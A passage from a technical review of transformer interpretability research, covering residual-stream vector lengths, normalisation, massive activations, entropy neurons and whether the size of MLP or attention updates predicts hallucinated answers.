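Real models then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, which this example leaves out. Adding (3, 4) to the state (3, 4) gives (6, 8), but both states normalise to (0.85, 1.13), so normalisation removes the direct effect of the addition and the second token's probability stays at 57%. Adding (−4, 3) to (3, 4) instead gives a normalised state of (−0.2, 1.4) and raises that probability to 83%.

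The update (3, 4) still has an indirect effect, because it lengthens the state and so makes later updates turn it less. If another layer adds (−4, 3) to the state (6, 8), the result is (2, 11), and the state turns by 27 degrees instead of the 45 degrees it would have turned without the first update. Some neurons seem to adjust the model's confidence through this effect.

An update can change the prediction and still make the model more certain. Adding (−4, 3) to the original state lowers output entropy from 0.68 to 0.45 nats. Adding (4, −3) afterwards restores the original state and raises the entropy back to 0.68. Both updates have length 5 and turn the state by 45 degrees, but they have opposite effects on confidence.

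### One scale factor for the whole state

Current models normalise the hidden state before each attention block and MLP, so these components receive its direction but not its length. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that every part of the state is therefore scaled by the same factor. Suppose the state has a part of length 3 that encodes a token's position and a perpendicular part of length 4 that encodes its meaning. Dividing by the total length of 5 leaves the position part with length 0.6. If the meaning part doubles to 8, the position part shrinks to 0.35, even though it encodes the same position.

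A component that writes a long vector can therefore weaken information it did not directly change. The practical effect may be small. In models trained to add numbers, Menary and colleagues changed the lengths of vectors inside attention heads by up to about 10%. This switched sharply focused attention to a different token in about 1% of cases.

### Growth with depth

Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer because each component adds an update to them. How fast they grow depends on the directions of the updates. The sum of 64 updates of length 1 has length 8 if they are all perpendicular and 64 if they all point the same way. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) studied how quickly the similarity between hidden states falls with the distance between layers. In fifteen of sixteen models, the result differed from what perpendicular updates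 would produce, and they attribute most of the difference to correlated updates. The remaining model showed the same pattern once they normalised each token's vector. A long hidden state can therefore be the sum of many small updates in similar directions.

In GPT-2 XL, the hidden state of an ordinary token gets about 4.5% longer per layer, so it is almost five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5. The MLP updates grow at about the same rate. Later MLPs in this model also produce longer outputs from random inputs, so much of the growth seems to come from the weights and not from the prompt. Other models differ, and in some the hidden state gets shorter in the last layers. Comparing raw update lengths across layers would mostly show these built-in trends.

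Dividing an update's length by the length of the state corrects for the state's growth, but the resulting ratio tends to fall with depth. At the start of training, all components write vectors of the same expected length, so later ones are shorter relative to the accumulated state. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that relative update size was fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The cosine between update and state also changed near the middle, from mostly negative to positive.

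The relatively small updates in the second half still affect the prediction. When Csordás and colleagues skipped one of these layers, later layers computed much the same updates as before, but the final prediction changed about as much as when they skipped an early layer. Predictions decoded from each layer also approached the final prediction mainly in the second half. The relative size of a layer's update is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output. Most of these measurements come from ten school maths problems, so the exact pattern may differ on other text.

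### Massive activations

The longest vectors in the residual stream usually belong to the first token. Their length comes from massive activations, a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report that one or two early layers write these values into the residual stream, and one or a few layers near the end of the network cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. The values persist in between because the intervening layers add comparatively little to the same coordinates.

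Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the origin to one layer in each model: layer 2 in Mistral-7B, 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Qwen3-8B. Sun and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen2.5-7B, so "a single layer" may be slightly too strong. In Qwen3-4B, the layer was the same for common-sense questions, maths, logic and free text, and for inputs of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

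A token's position is the main trigger of massive activations. In seven models, Sun and colleagues put each token of the vocabulary in first position, and over 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there but rarely did so later in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This steers its vector in a direction that the MLP strongly amplifies. Full stops and newlines can also develop massive activations, because in several early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

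Researchers still disagree about the details of the amplification. The MLPs in these models multiply two functions of their input, so the output can grow with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues' explanation assumes that the MLP's nonlinear function leaves the relevant values almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this approximately true in only one of six models. They argue that a single input coordinate controls the amplification.

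In Llama 3.2 1B, a large value at coordinate 894 of the MLP's input can trigger massive activations. In a sequence of five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 at this coordinate, while its other coordinates were all below 2 in absolute value. Mao and colleagues also fed the MLP random numbers instead of a real hidden state. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. The largest output value could reach about 400. An MLP can therefore produce a very large update even when there is no meaningful text for the model to be uncertain about.

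The size of massive activations also has little to do with how well a model predicts text. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different settings and measured perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Training setup | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training data | 9.5 | 1,848 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 520 |

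These comparisons are between models, so activation size could still vary with uncertainty across prompts within one model. But a threshold in raw units that works for one model would probably fail for another.

Massive activations can also make an average misleading. If the first token's hidden state has length 1,000 and every other token's has length 10, the average is 59.5 in a prompt of 20 tokens and 19.9 in a prompt of 100, even though the ordinary tokens have the same length in both. A researcher can avoid this by excluding tokens with massive activations from the average. Removing the large values from the model is much riskier. When Shi and colleagues zeroed the largest coordinates of the first token in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a two-choice common-sense test fell from 80% to 49%, about the level of guessing. Zeroing random coordinates of that token also reduced accuracy, to 56%.

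### Word frequency and the kind of text

Among ordinary tokens, rare ones tend to have longer vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier evidence that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings, which are the starting vectors of the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same effect in the vectors that BERT's attention heads compute from words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length.

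The influence of frequency may fade in later layers. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) scored how unusual each token's hidden state was in three BERT-type models. The score depended strongly on frequency in the lower layers and much less in the upper ones. This is only indirect evidence about magnitude, because the score measures how far a hidden state lies from the usual region, not its length.

Name frequency could easily produce a false signal of uncertainty, because models make more errors about rare names, as they did about the less popular basketball players. If updates are longer at "Ambleside" than at "Paris", their length will help predict errors even if it reflects only how common the name is.

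In an informal analysis on an online forum, one author makes the broader claim that activation magnitudes alone predict properties of the input text. The author gave six small Pythia and GPT-2 models sentences on ten subjects and in twelve styles, then estimated the distribution of activation values for each combination of subject and style, ignoring which coordinate each value came from. Each new sentence was assigned to the combination under which its values were most likely.

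The method recognised Japanese very well, and Spanish and capital letters fairly well. For many subjects its F1 score was between 0.2 and 0.35, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. Using only extreme values slightly improved the results in four models, but it failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models.

This evidence is weak because another language model wrote all the sentences and the analysis has not been peer reviewed. The author also used signed values rather than magnitudes alone, and did not test uncertainty. Still, the results are a reason to keep language and capitalisation constant when comparing magnitudes.

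### Updates that cancel each other

Two updates of length 5 cancel if they point in opposite directions, as (−4, 3) and (4, −3) do. Their lengths sum to 10, although the state ends where it began. The layers that write and later cancel massive activations are an extreme example.

Normalisation can also undo much of an update's effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, using eleven BERT-type models and small versions of GPT-2 and OPT. They estimated how much every token in the text had contributed to each token's vector, then checked how the ranking of these contributions changed after the MLP, after the model added the MLP's output to the existing state, and after the next normalisation. The MLP changed the ranking considerably, but the two later steps reversed much of the change.

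One reason is that in most layers of BERT and GPT-2 the existing state was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. Another is that the normalisation's learned weights tended to be small for the coordinates where the MLP's output had its largest values, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT-type models and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest weights, the MLP's average effect on the ranking fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2, where 0 means no change.

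An MLP update can thus be long mainly because of coordinates that the next component hardly uses. If one coordinate has a weight of 0.1, a value of 20 there counts the same as a value of 2 in a coordinate with weight 1. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight before computing the length would be fairer. Kobayashi and colleagues measured which tokens contribute to a vector, not how the prediction changes, so their results don't show how much the cancelled updates matter for the output.

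### Baselines for a magnitude signal

A magnitude signal should at least be compared with output entropy at the token where the model gives its answer. For longer answers, *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the mean and maximum of the token entropies. This baseline is harder to beat because it can detect a single uncertain word in an otherwise confident answer. It needs only one run of the model and no access to hidden states.

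*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own hallucination detector with a broader set of baselines: token entropy, average entropy over the answer, semantic entropy and a probe on hidden states. The probe is especially relevant to a magnitude signal because it can use the hidden state's direction. If it does much better than a score based on the hidden state's length, measuring only the length discards useful information.

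None of these baselines shows whether the signal merely reflects the layer, the token or its position. A fair test compares the same component at the same position in prompts of equal length and leaves out tokens with massive activations. It also includes two predictors that need no model, the frequency of the rarest word in the question and the length of the answer. If these predict errors as well as the norm of an MLP update does, there is no reason to attribute the result to uncertainty.

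## Can large activations themselves lower a model's confidence?

In several models, a few neurons in the last layer lower the model's confidence by making the residual stream longer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They call these entropy neurons, a name from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, who had noticed that raising these neurons' activations changes output entropy more than raising those of other neurons. The mechanism is good evidence that magnitude can affect confidence, but much weaker evidence that long updates indicate uncertainty, because some of these neurons are most active on text that the model predicts easily.

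### How a longer vector shrinks the logits

An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $w$, scaled by its activation $n$, to the hidden state $h$. In an entropy neuron, $w$ points in a direction that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ nearly ignores, so $W_U w \approx 0$ and the addition hardly changes any logit directly. It can still lengthen the hidden state, and the final normalisation divides by that length. If $z$ is the original list of logits, the new list is

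$$z' = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_U(h+nw)}{\|h+nw\|} \approx \frac{\|h\|}{\|h+nw\|}\,z$$

Every logit shrinks by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the gaps between them narrow, so the softmax produces a flatter distribution.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the hidden state, the logits halve to 1, 0.5 and 0. The first token is still the most likely, but the probabilities are now 51%, 31% and 19%, and the entropy rises to 1.02 nats.

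Doubling the hidden state's length takes a very large update. By Pythagoras' theorem, an update perpendicular to the state must be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, times as long as the state. An update as long as the state raises the entropy to 0.95, and one a tenth as long raises it by only 0.002.

A shorter update is enough if the hidden state already has a large component in the ignored directions. Suppose the state has a part of length 3 that affects the logits and a perpendicular part of length 4 that doesn't, for a total length of 5. An update of length 1 can then lengthen or shorten the ignored part:

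| Update to the ignored part | Total length | Logits | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 |
| From 4 to 5 | 5.83 | 1.71, 0.86, 0 | 0.89 |
| From 4 to 3 | 4.24 | 2.36, 1.18, 0 | 0.76 |

Both updates have length 1, but one lowers the model's confidence and the other raises it. An update affects confidence by changing the length of the hidden state, and that change depends on the update's direction as well as its size.

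### Six neurons in GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons in the last layer with a long output vector and an unusually even effect on the logits. They measured evenness by the variance across the vocabulary:

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{W_U^{(t)}\cdot w}{\|W_U^{(t)}\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

Here $W_U^{(t)}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. When the variance is low, the neuron changes all logits by a similar amount, which barely affects the softmax because adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that such a neuron must help the model in some other way, since weight decay would otherwise have shrunk its long vector. They selected six of the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

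They used singular value decomposition to find out where these neurons write. This method splits the unembedding matrix into perpendicular input directions and measures how strongly each one affects the logits. In GPT-2 Small, roughly the weakest dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits, and all six neurons write almost entirely to these directions.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off values during training, encourages a model to leave part of its hidden state almost unused by the output. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and about ten directions were much weaker in the version trained with it. The weak subspace may also have another function, since they cite work by Cancedda that links it to attention sinks. A hidden state may therefore be long in these directions for reasons other than entropy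 neurons.

### Ablation with the normalisation frozen

To show that the neurons act through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the ablation while holding the divisor in the final normalisation at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is then

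$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons were about the same as their total effects. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons of this kind in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Gemma 2B and two Pythia models, where most of the effect must come from changes to the logits themselves. The average effect of a single neuron is small. In Llama 2 7B, removing one changed the mean output entropy by at most a few hundredths of a nat.

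The effect on individual tokens can be much larger. Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of neuron 2378, one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small, at its average. Loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose, sometimes sharply, where it had been confidently wrong. For example, a text about skin treatments misspells "Mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model assigned a high probability to "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from this wrong prediction.

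Neuron 2378 thus works as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss on each correct prediction and greatly lowers it on the occasional confident mistake. A hedge is useful precisely when the model doesn't distinguish its confident mistakes from its other confident predictions, so high activation in this neuron doesn't indicate that a particular answer is likely to be wrong.

### Repeated text

The clearest evidence on when entropy neurons become active comes from repeated text. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that came after it. If "Mr" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Mr Smith", an induction head attends to "Smith" and raises its probability as the next word.

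Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, loss and output entropy fell considerably, while the activation of neuron 2378 rose. When they held that activation at its average over the original passage, entropy during the copy fell by up to a further 70%. In ordinary web text that repeated a six-token phrase, the reduction was up to 20%.

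In this experiment, the neuron's output vector is longest where the model is most confident. The neuron lowers the model's confidence there, but the induction heads raise it by more. A researcher who used the length of the neuron's output as a measure of uncertainty would therefore rank the two halves of the text in the wrong order.

The six neurons don't all behave alike. Holding neurons 584 and 2123 at their first-half averages slightly raised entropy during the copy, so their extra activity had made the model more confident. This could happen if they shorten the part of the hidden state that the unembedding ignores, as in the last row of the earlier table. Neuron 2870 is strongly active only for the first few tokens of a repetition, when the text might still diverge from the original, for example if the second "Mr" introduces someone else.

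Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether induction heads activate the neurons. When they effectively switched off the strongest induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token, the activation of neuron 2378 fell from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average during repetition reduced the activation only to about 8. That average contains little information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that text is repeating. The signal probably reaches it through other components, because the direct contribution of induction heads to most of the six neurons often has the opposite sign.

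### Neurons that follow word frequency

If a model has no information about the next token, its best prediction is the overall frequency of each token in its training data. Pythia 410M's predictions tend to move closer to these frequencies as the model becomes less confident. Stolfo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.63 between the entropy of its predictions and their divergence from the token frequencies.

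They then searched the last layer for neurons that control this movement. The relevant direction in logit space is

$$v_t = \log p_t - \text{mean}(\log p)$$

where $p_t$ is the frequency of token $t$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the logits favours common tokens, and subtracting it favours rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues ablated individual neurons, once normally and once with the component of the logits along $v$ restored to its original value. For five neurons in Pythia 410M, restoring it removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss. They call these token-frequency neurons and found similar ones in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

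A small example shows how token-frequency neurons differ from entropy neurons. Suppose the only tokens are "the", "bridge" and "1932", with frequencies of about 87%, 12% and 2%, so that $v$ is (2, 0, −2). The model's logits are (0, 1, 2), so "1932" is the most likely token. Adding half of $v$ gives (1, 1, 1), and entropy rises from 0.83 to its maximum of 1.10. Adding all of $v$ gives (2, 1, 0), which returns entropy to 0.83 but makes "the" the most likely token. A token-frequency neuron can therefore change the ranking of tokens, and entropy can rise and then fall as the neuron adds more of $v$.

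The same neuron can lower a model's confidence in one context and raise it in another. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens. This moves predictions towards token frequencies, because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. The neuron raises entropy on correct predictions in ordinary text. But capping its activation during repeated passages raised entropy, so its extra activity there made the model more confident. The magnitude of the neuron's output would be a poor guide to either effect.

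An informal analysis on an online forum found a related structure in another model of about GPT-2's size. Coordinate 275 of that model's 768-number hidden state represented token frequencies. If the normalised state were negative in that coordinate and zero in all the others, the model would give each token a probability roughly equal to its overall frequency. The author suggests that neurons push the coordinate further from zero in ambiguous contexts and back towards zero when they detect a specific fact.

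Coordinates 360 and 573 had a similar role. A vector fitted to reproduce token frequencies had about half its magnitude in coordinate 275 and a quarter in each of these two. Coordinate 360 favours tokens that begin a document, and 573 favours tokens that continue a word.

The author traced the role of coordinate 275 to chance. Before training, the vector for "the" happened to have an extreme value of −3.7 there. Because "the" is common, the first training steps gave this coordinate a consistent sign across most of the text, and later steps reinforced it. Another model would presumably use different coordinates, or spread the same information over many. This model also had no bias terms in the unembedding, which could otherwise have stored token frequencies.

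A large value in this coordinate goes with a less confident prediction because of what the coordinate represents. The same value in another coordinate would mean something else, and the norm of the hidden state would not distinguish the two cases. The analysis also covers only 600 training steps and includes no ablations, so the suggested role of individual neurons is untested.

### Taking the normalisation away

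If entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, they should stop working when its divisor no longer depends on the hidden state. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in each of GPT-2's normalisation layers with a fixed average. They changed one layer at a time and trained the model further after each change, because replacing all the divisors at once destroyed its performance.

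In GPT-2 Medium, they identified the same three entropy neurons before and after removing normalisation. Fixing these neurons at their average activation raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without normalisation. This supports Stolfo and colleagues' account, though the result is nearly inevitable for any neuron that writes only in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. Fixing the neurons also had a smaller effect in a control model that received the same additional training but kept its normalisation, so training alone had weakened them somewhat.

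The modified model was overconfident. Its average output entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose to 0.034 from about 0.019. The paper prints the lower figure as 0.0019 but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large to be explained by the disabled neurons alone. The attention blocks and MLPs also received inputs of less regular size, which may have made them worse at expressing uncertainty.

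### Does the ranking really stay the same?

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. They gave five models a false statement followed by its own beginning, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", give the answer it had learned, or say something else. The models always chose the most likely token, and rescaling the logits doesn't change which token that is, so an entropy neuron that only rescales logits would not affect the answer.

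Fixing the neurons at their average activation changed the type of answer in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. Fixing most of 100 random sets of neurons changed it less often, so these neurons are not perfectly neutral, but the result largely confirms that they don't change the ranking at ordinary activation levels.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, often in favour of learned knowledge. Their results support the claim about learned knowledge only in some models. The table shows how often each kind of answer changed to a copied one after entropy neurons were ablated, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

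| Model | Learned answers that became copied | Other answers that became copied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, removing entropy neurons turned fewer learned answers into copied ones than removing random neurons did. Most of the increase in copying came from answers that had been neither learned nor copied. Only Mistral showed a clear shift from learned answers to copied ones.

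More extreme interventions can change the answer completely. When Tighidet and colleagues fixed the neurons' activations at three standard deviations above their average, the type of answer changed in 99.5% of cases in Llama-3-8B but in only 1.0% in Phi-1.5. These directions still have a small direct effect on the logits through the unembedding, so a large enough write can probably alter the ranking. An experiment that multiplies a neuron's activation until entropy rises may therefore provide little evidence about the neuron's normal function.

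The link with magnitude is also less clear in Llama-3-8B. Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons that affect the logits evenly and align with the weak subspace. In this model, those neurons had shorter output vectors than most others, so a search for long vectors would have missed them.

### Entropy neurons and missing context

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied entropy neurons in this setting, where the model often needs to copy from a passage. They argue that these neurons can make a correct answer look uncertain because the model took it from the passage.

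The evidence comes mainly from ablations on CoQA. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the activation of entropy neurons in all three models tested, which matches the findings from repeated text. Yet output entropy rose, and the correct answers became less probable. Removing 30 entropy neurons lowered entropy, whereas removing 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. The induction heads thus raise confidence overall, while the entropy neurons they activate offset part of the increase.

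Kuleshova and colleagues selected the neurons only by their low LogitVar. They did not require a long output vector or freeze the normalisation during ablation, so some of these neurons may affect entropy through a mechanism other than normalisation.

They also built a detector that lowers an answer's entropy score when induction heads are active. On CoQA, its AUROC was within 0.01 of average entropy's in five of the six models, though it did better on longer answers and summaries. The larger gains don't show that entropy neurons had distorted the original score, because inactive induction heads predicted hallucinations by themselves, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73. Adding that information could therefore help for reasons unrelated to the neurons.

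These results suggest the opposite of what the magnitude claim predicts for missing context. When a passage contains the answer, induction heads can copy it and entropy neurons become more active. Without the passage, the neurons lose this source of activation and might write shorter vectors even as output entropy rises. Other inputs could still activate them, and the neurons might respond differently when the model lacks a fact it should have learned in training.

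Stolfo and colleagues ran a comparison similar to the passage-removal test. They replaced the first copy of a repeated passage with unrelated text of equal length, so the model could no longer copy from it. Most of the six neurons were more active with the original passage than with the unrelated text. Running the same comparison with questions and answers would show whether this also holds when the missing text is a fact.

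## Do large MLP or attention updates predict wrong answers?

Several detectors predict wrong answers from layer updates, but they give little support to the claim that large updates signal errors. Most measure an update's direction or its effect on the prediction, and use its length little or not at all. The studies that report whether larger changes accompany right or wrong answers also have conflicting results. When a model answers from retrieved documents, some MLPs change the decoded prediction more in hallucinated answers than in accurate ones. On exam-style questions, the hidden state takes a longer path through the layers, relative to the distance between its start and end points, when the answer is right.

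### MLPs and copying heads in retrieval-based answers

A model can contradict a document that contains the right answer. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) asked in *ReDeEP* whether this happens because the model relies too much on what it learned in training. They mainly studied Llama-2-7B-Chat on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, news summaries and descriptions of structured data in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. They considered cases where the retrieved text was accurate and relevant, so the problem was the model's failure to use it.

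Their first measure, the External Context Score, estimates how much of the supplied text ends up in the response. For each head, they take the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention and average those tokens' final hidden states into one vector $e$. They then compare it with the final hidden state of the current token $n$:

$$E_n^{(\ell,h)} = \cos\big(e,\; x_n^{(L)}\big)$$

A high score means the current token resembles the content the head attended to. The attention weights only select tokens, as in the score that Liu and colleagues used to compare passages.

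The second measure, the Parametric Knowledge Score, is the one that concerns MLPs. It applies the logit lens to the hidden state just before and just after an MLP, which gives two predictions $p$ and $q$. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

$$P_n^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

Suppose the passage gives the year as 1932. Before a late MLP, the decoded prediction gives "1932" a probability of 90% and "1958" 10%. If the MLP lowers "1932" to 40%, the score is 0.15 nats. An update that only lengthens the hidden state scores zero, because the final normalisation removes its effect.

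Sun and colleagues averaged both scores over the tokens of each response. The context score was higher in accurate responses than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to (correlation 0.41). The MLP score was instead higher in hallucinated responses, especially in later layers, whose MLPs Sun and colleagues call "Knowledge FFNs". They conclude that these MLPs add too much stored knowledge while the information from the copying heads gets lost.

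Attention usually reached the right information, so "gets lost" is more accurate than "gets ignored". In 77.5% of the hallucinated responses that GPT-4o checked, it found that the segment with the most attention contained the information that the response contradicted. A measure based only on attention weights could easily miss this kind of failure.

However, a high MLP score does not imply a long update, because the same update changes an undecided prediction much more than a settled one. If an MLP raises one of two logits by 1, a probability of 50% becomes 73% and the score is about 0.03, while a probability of 99% becomes 99.6% and the score is below 0.001. Hallucinated responses could therefore have higher scores because their predictions were less settled before the late MLPs, even if the MLPs wrote vectors of the same length. Sun and colleagues measured the change in the prediction,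 not the update's length, so their finding supports the magnitude claim only loosely. The effect may also be small in absolute terms, since they multiplied the differences by ten million before plotting them.

### How much do the MLPs contribute to ReDeEP?

To test for a causal role, Sun and colleagues took the five MLPs most closely linked to hallucination and multiplied their output by ten. On accurate responses, this changed the model's loss more than doing the same to MLPs in neighbouring layers. Replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers also had a larger effect than doing this to other heads in the same layers. These experiments show that the model's predictions are sensitive to the selected components. But multiplying an MLP's output by ten takes it far outside its normal range, so the test provides little evidence about whether ordinary variation in that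 output leads to hallucinations.

They also reduced MLP updates during generation. Whenever the combined hallucination score passed a threshold, they multiplied the output of the copying heads by 5 and that of the Knowledge FFNs by 0.2. On a second dataset, Dolly, the factors were 2 and 0.5. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the unmodified models, and its judgments suggested that hallucinations fell somewhat. Because the method changes heads and MLPs together, the improvement may have come entirely from the heads.

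The detector, also called ReDeEP, adds up the MLP scores of selected layers and subtracts the context scores of selected heads. Sun and colleagues tested each part separately. The table gives the AUROC on RAGTruth for the version that scores individual tokens.

| Model | MLP score alone | Context score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
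| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

The MLP score is better than chance but adds less than 0.02 to the context score. In a version that scores chunks of text, it adds between 0.04 and 0.10, although by itself it reaches only 0.61 to 0.66. On Dolly, the MLP score is sometimes better than the context score. For example, with Llama-3-8B and chunks of text, the MLP score was 0.73 and the context score was 0.62.

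The late-layer explanation also fits some models better than others. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose how many MLPs to include. For Llama-3-8B, the token version of their detector used 30 of the model's 32 MLPs, so it doesn't depend on just a few Knowledge FFNs near the end.

### Longer paths through the layers in right answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, looked at size more directly and needed no trained probe. They average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives a sequence of vectors $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$. Their magnitude feature is the average distance between neighbouring layers, divided by the distance between the first and last vectors:

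$$\text{Mag} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{\|h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\|}{\|h_L-h_0\|}$$

Each step $h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$ is the sum of an attention block's update and an MLP's update. A second feature does the same with the angles between neighbouring vectors.

In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, right answers had a larger magnitude feature and a smaller angle feature than wrong ones. This held for competition maths, problems that require a theorem, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Taken at face value, the difference in magnitude is the opposite of what the magnitude claim predicts.

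But because of the division, the feature measures how indirect the path is, which fits Wang and colleagues' description of the paths for right answers as more convoluted. The feature times the number of layers equals the total length of the path divided by the straight-line distance from start to finish. A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has length 7 and ends 5 from its start, so its ratio is 1.4. If every update doubles in length, the ratio is still 1.4. A higher value can mean that later layers undo more of what earlier ones wrote, even if the typical update is no larger.

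CoE-C, one of the two scores built from these features, leaves out the division. Longer steps count as a sign of a right answer in this score, but it combines them with the angles, so its success would not show that length is responsible.

The comparison could also partly reflect answer length, if wrong answers in maths tend to be longer. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the differences between them, which can shorten the steps between layers. Dividing by the total distance corrects for this only if that distance shrinks at the same rate.

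Wang and colleagues attribute the larger angles in wrong answers to intermediate states lying closer to the origin, which would mean that the hidden states are shorter vectors. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot made with principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average vector first. The plot's origin would then be the average state, and a point near it could still represent a long vector.

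### Updates that attention does not account for

A layer's total update combines the updates from its attention block and its MLP. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, asked which of the two dominates and whether this differs in hallucinated answers. They did not compare the two contributions directly, because the MLP computes its output from a hidden state that already includes the attention update. A large MLP contribution might therefore only strengthen the attention update.

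They instead check whether the update points towards the tokens that received attention. For token $i$, they project the layer's update onto the hidden state of every token $j$ in the text:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\Delta x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|}$$

A softmax turns the projections into shares that sum to one. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these shares and the attention weights, averaged over heads and restricted to the tokens with the most attention. If the score is low, the update mostly contains information from the tokens that received attention. Zhang and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the MLP has added information that did not come from those tokens.

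The length of the update also affects this comparison, even though it is described as a comparison of directions. For example, projections of 2, 1 and 0 give the first token a share of 67%. Doubling the update's length without changing its direction makes the projections 4, 2 and 0 and raises the first token's share to 87%.

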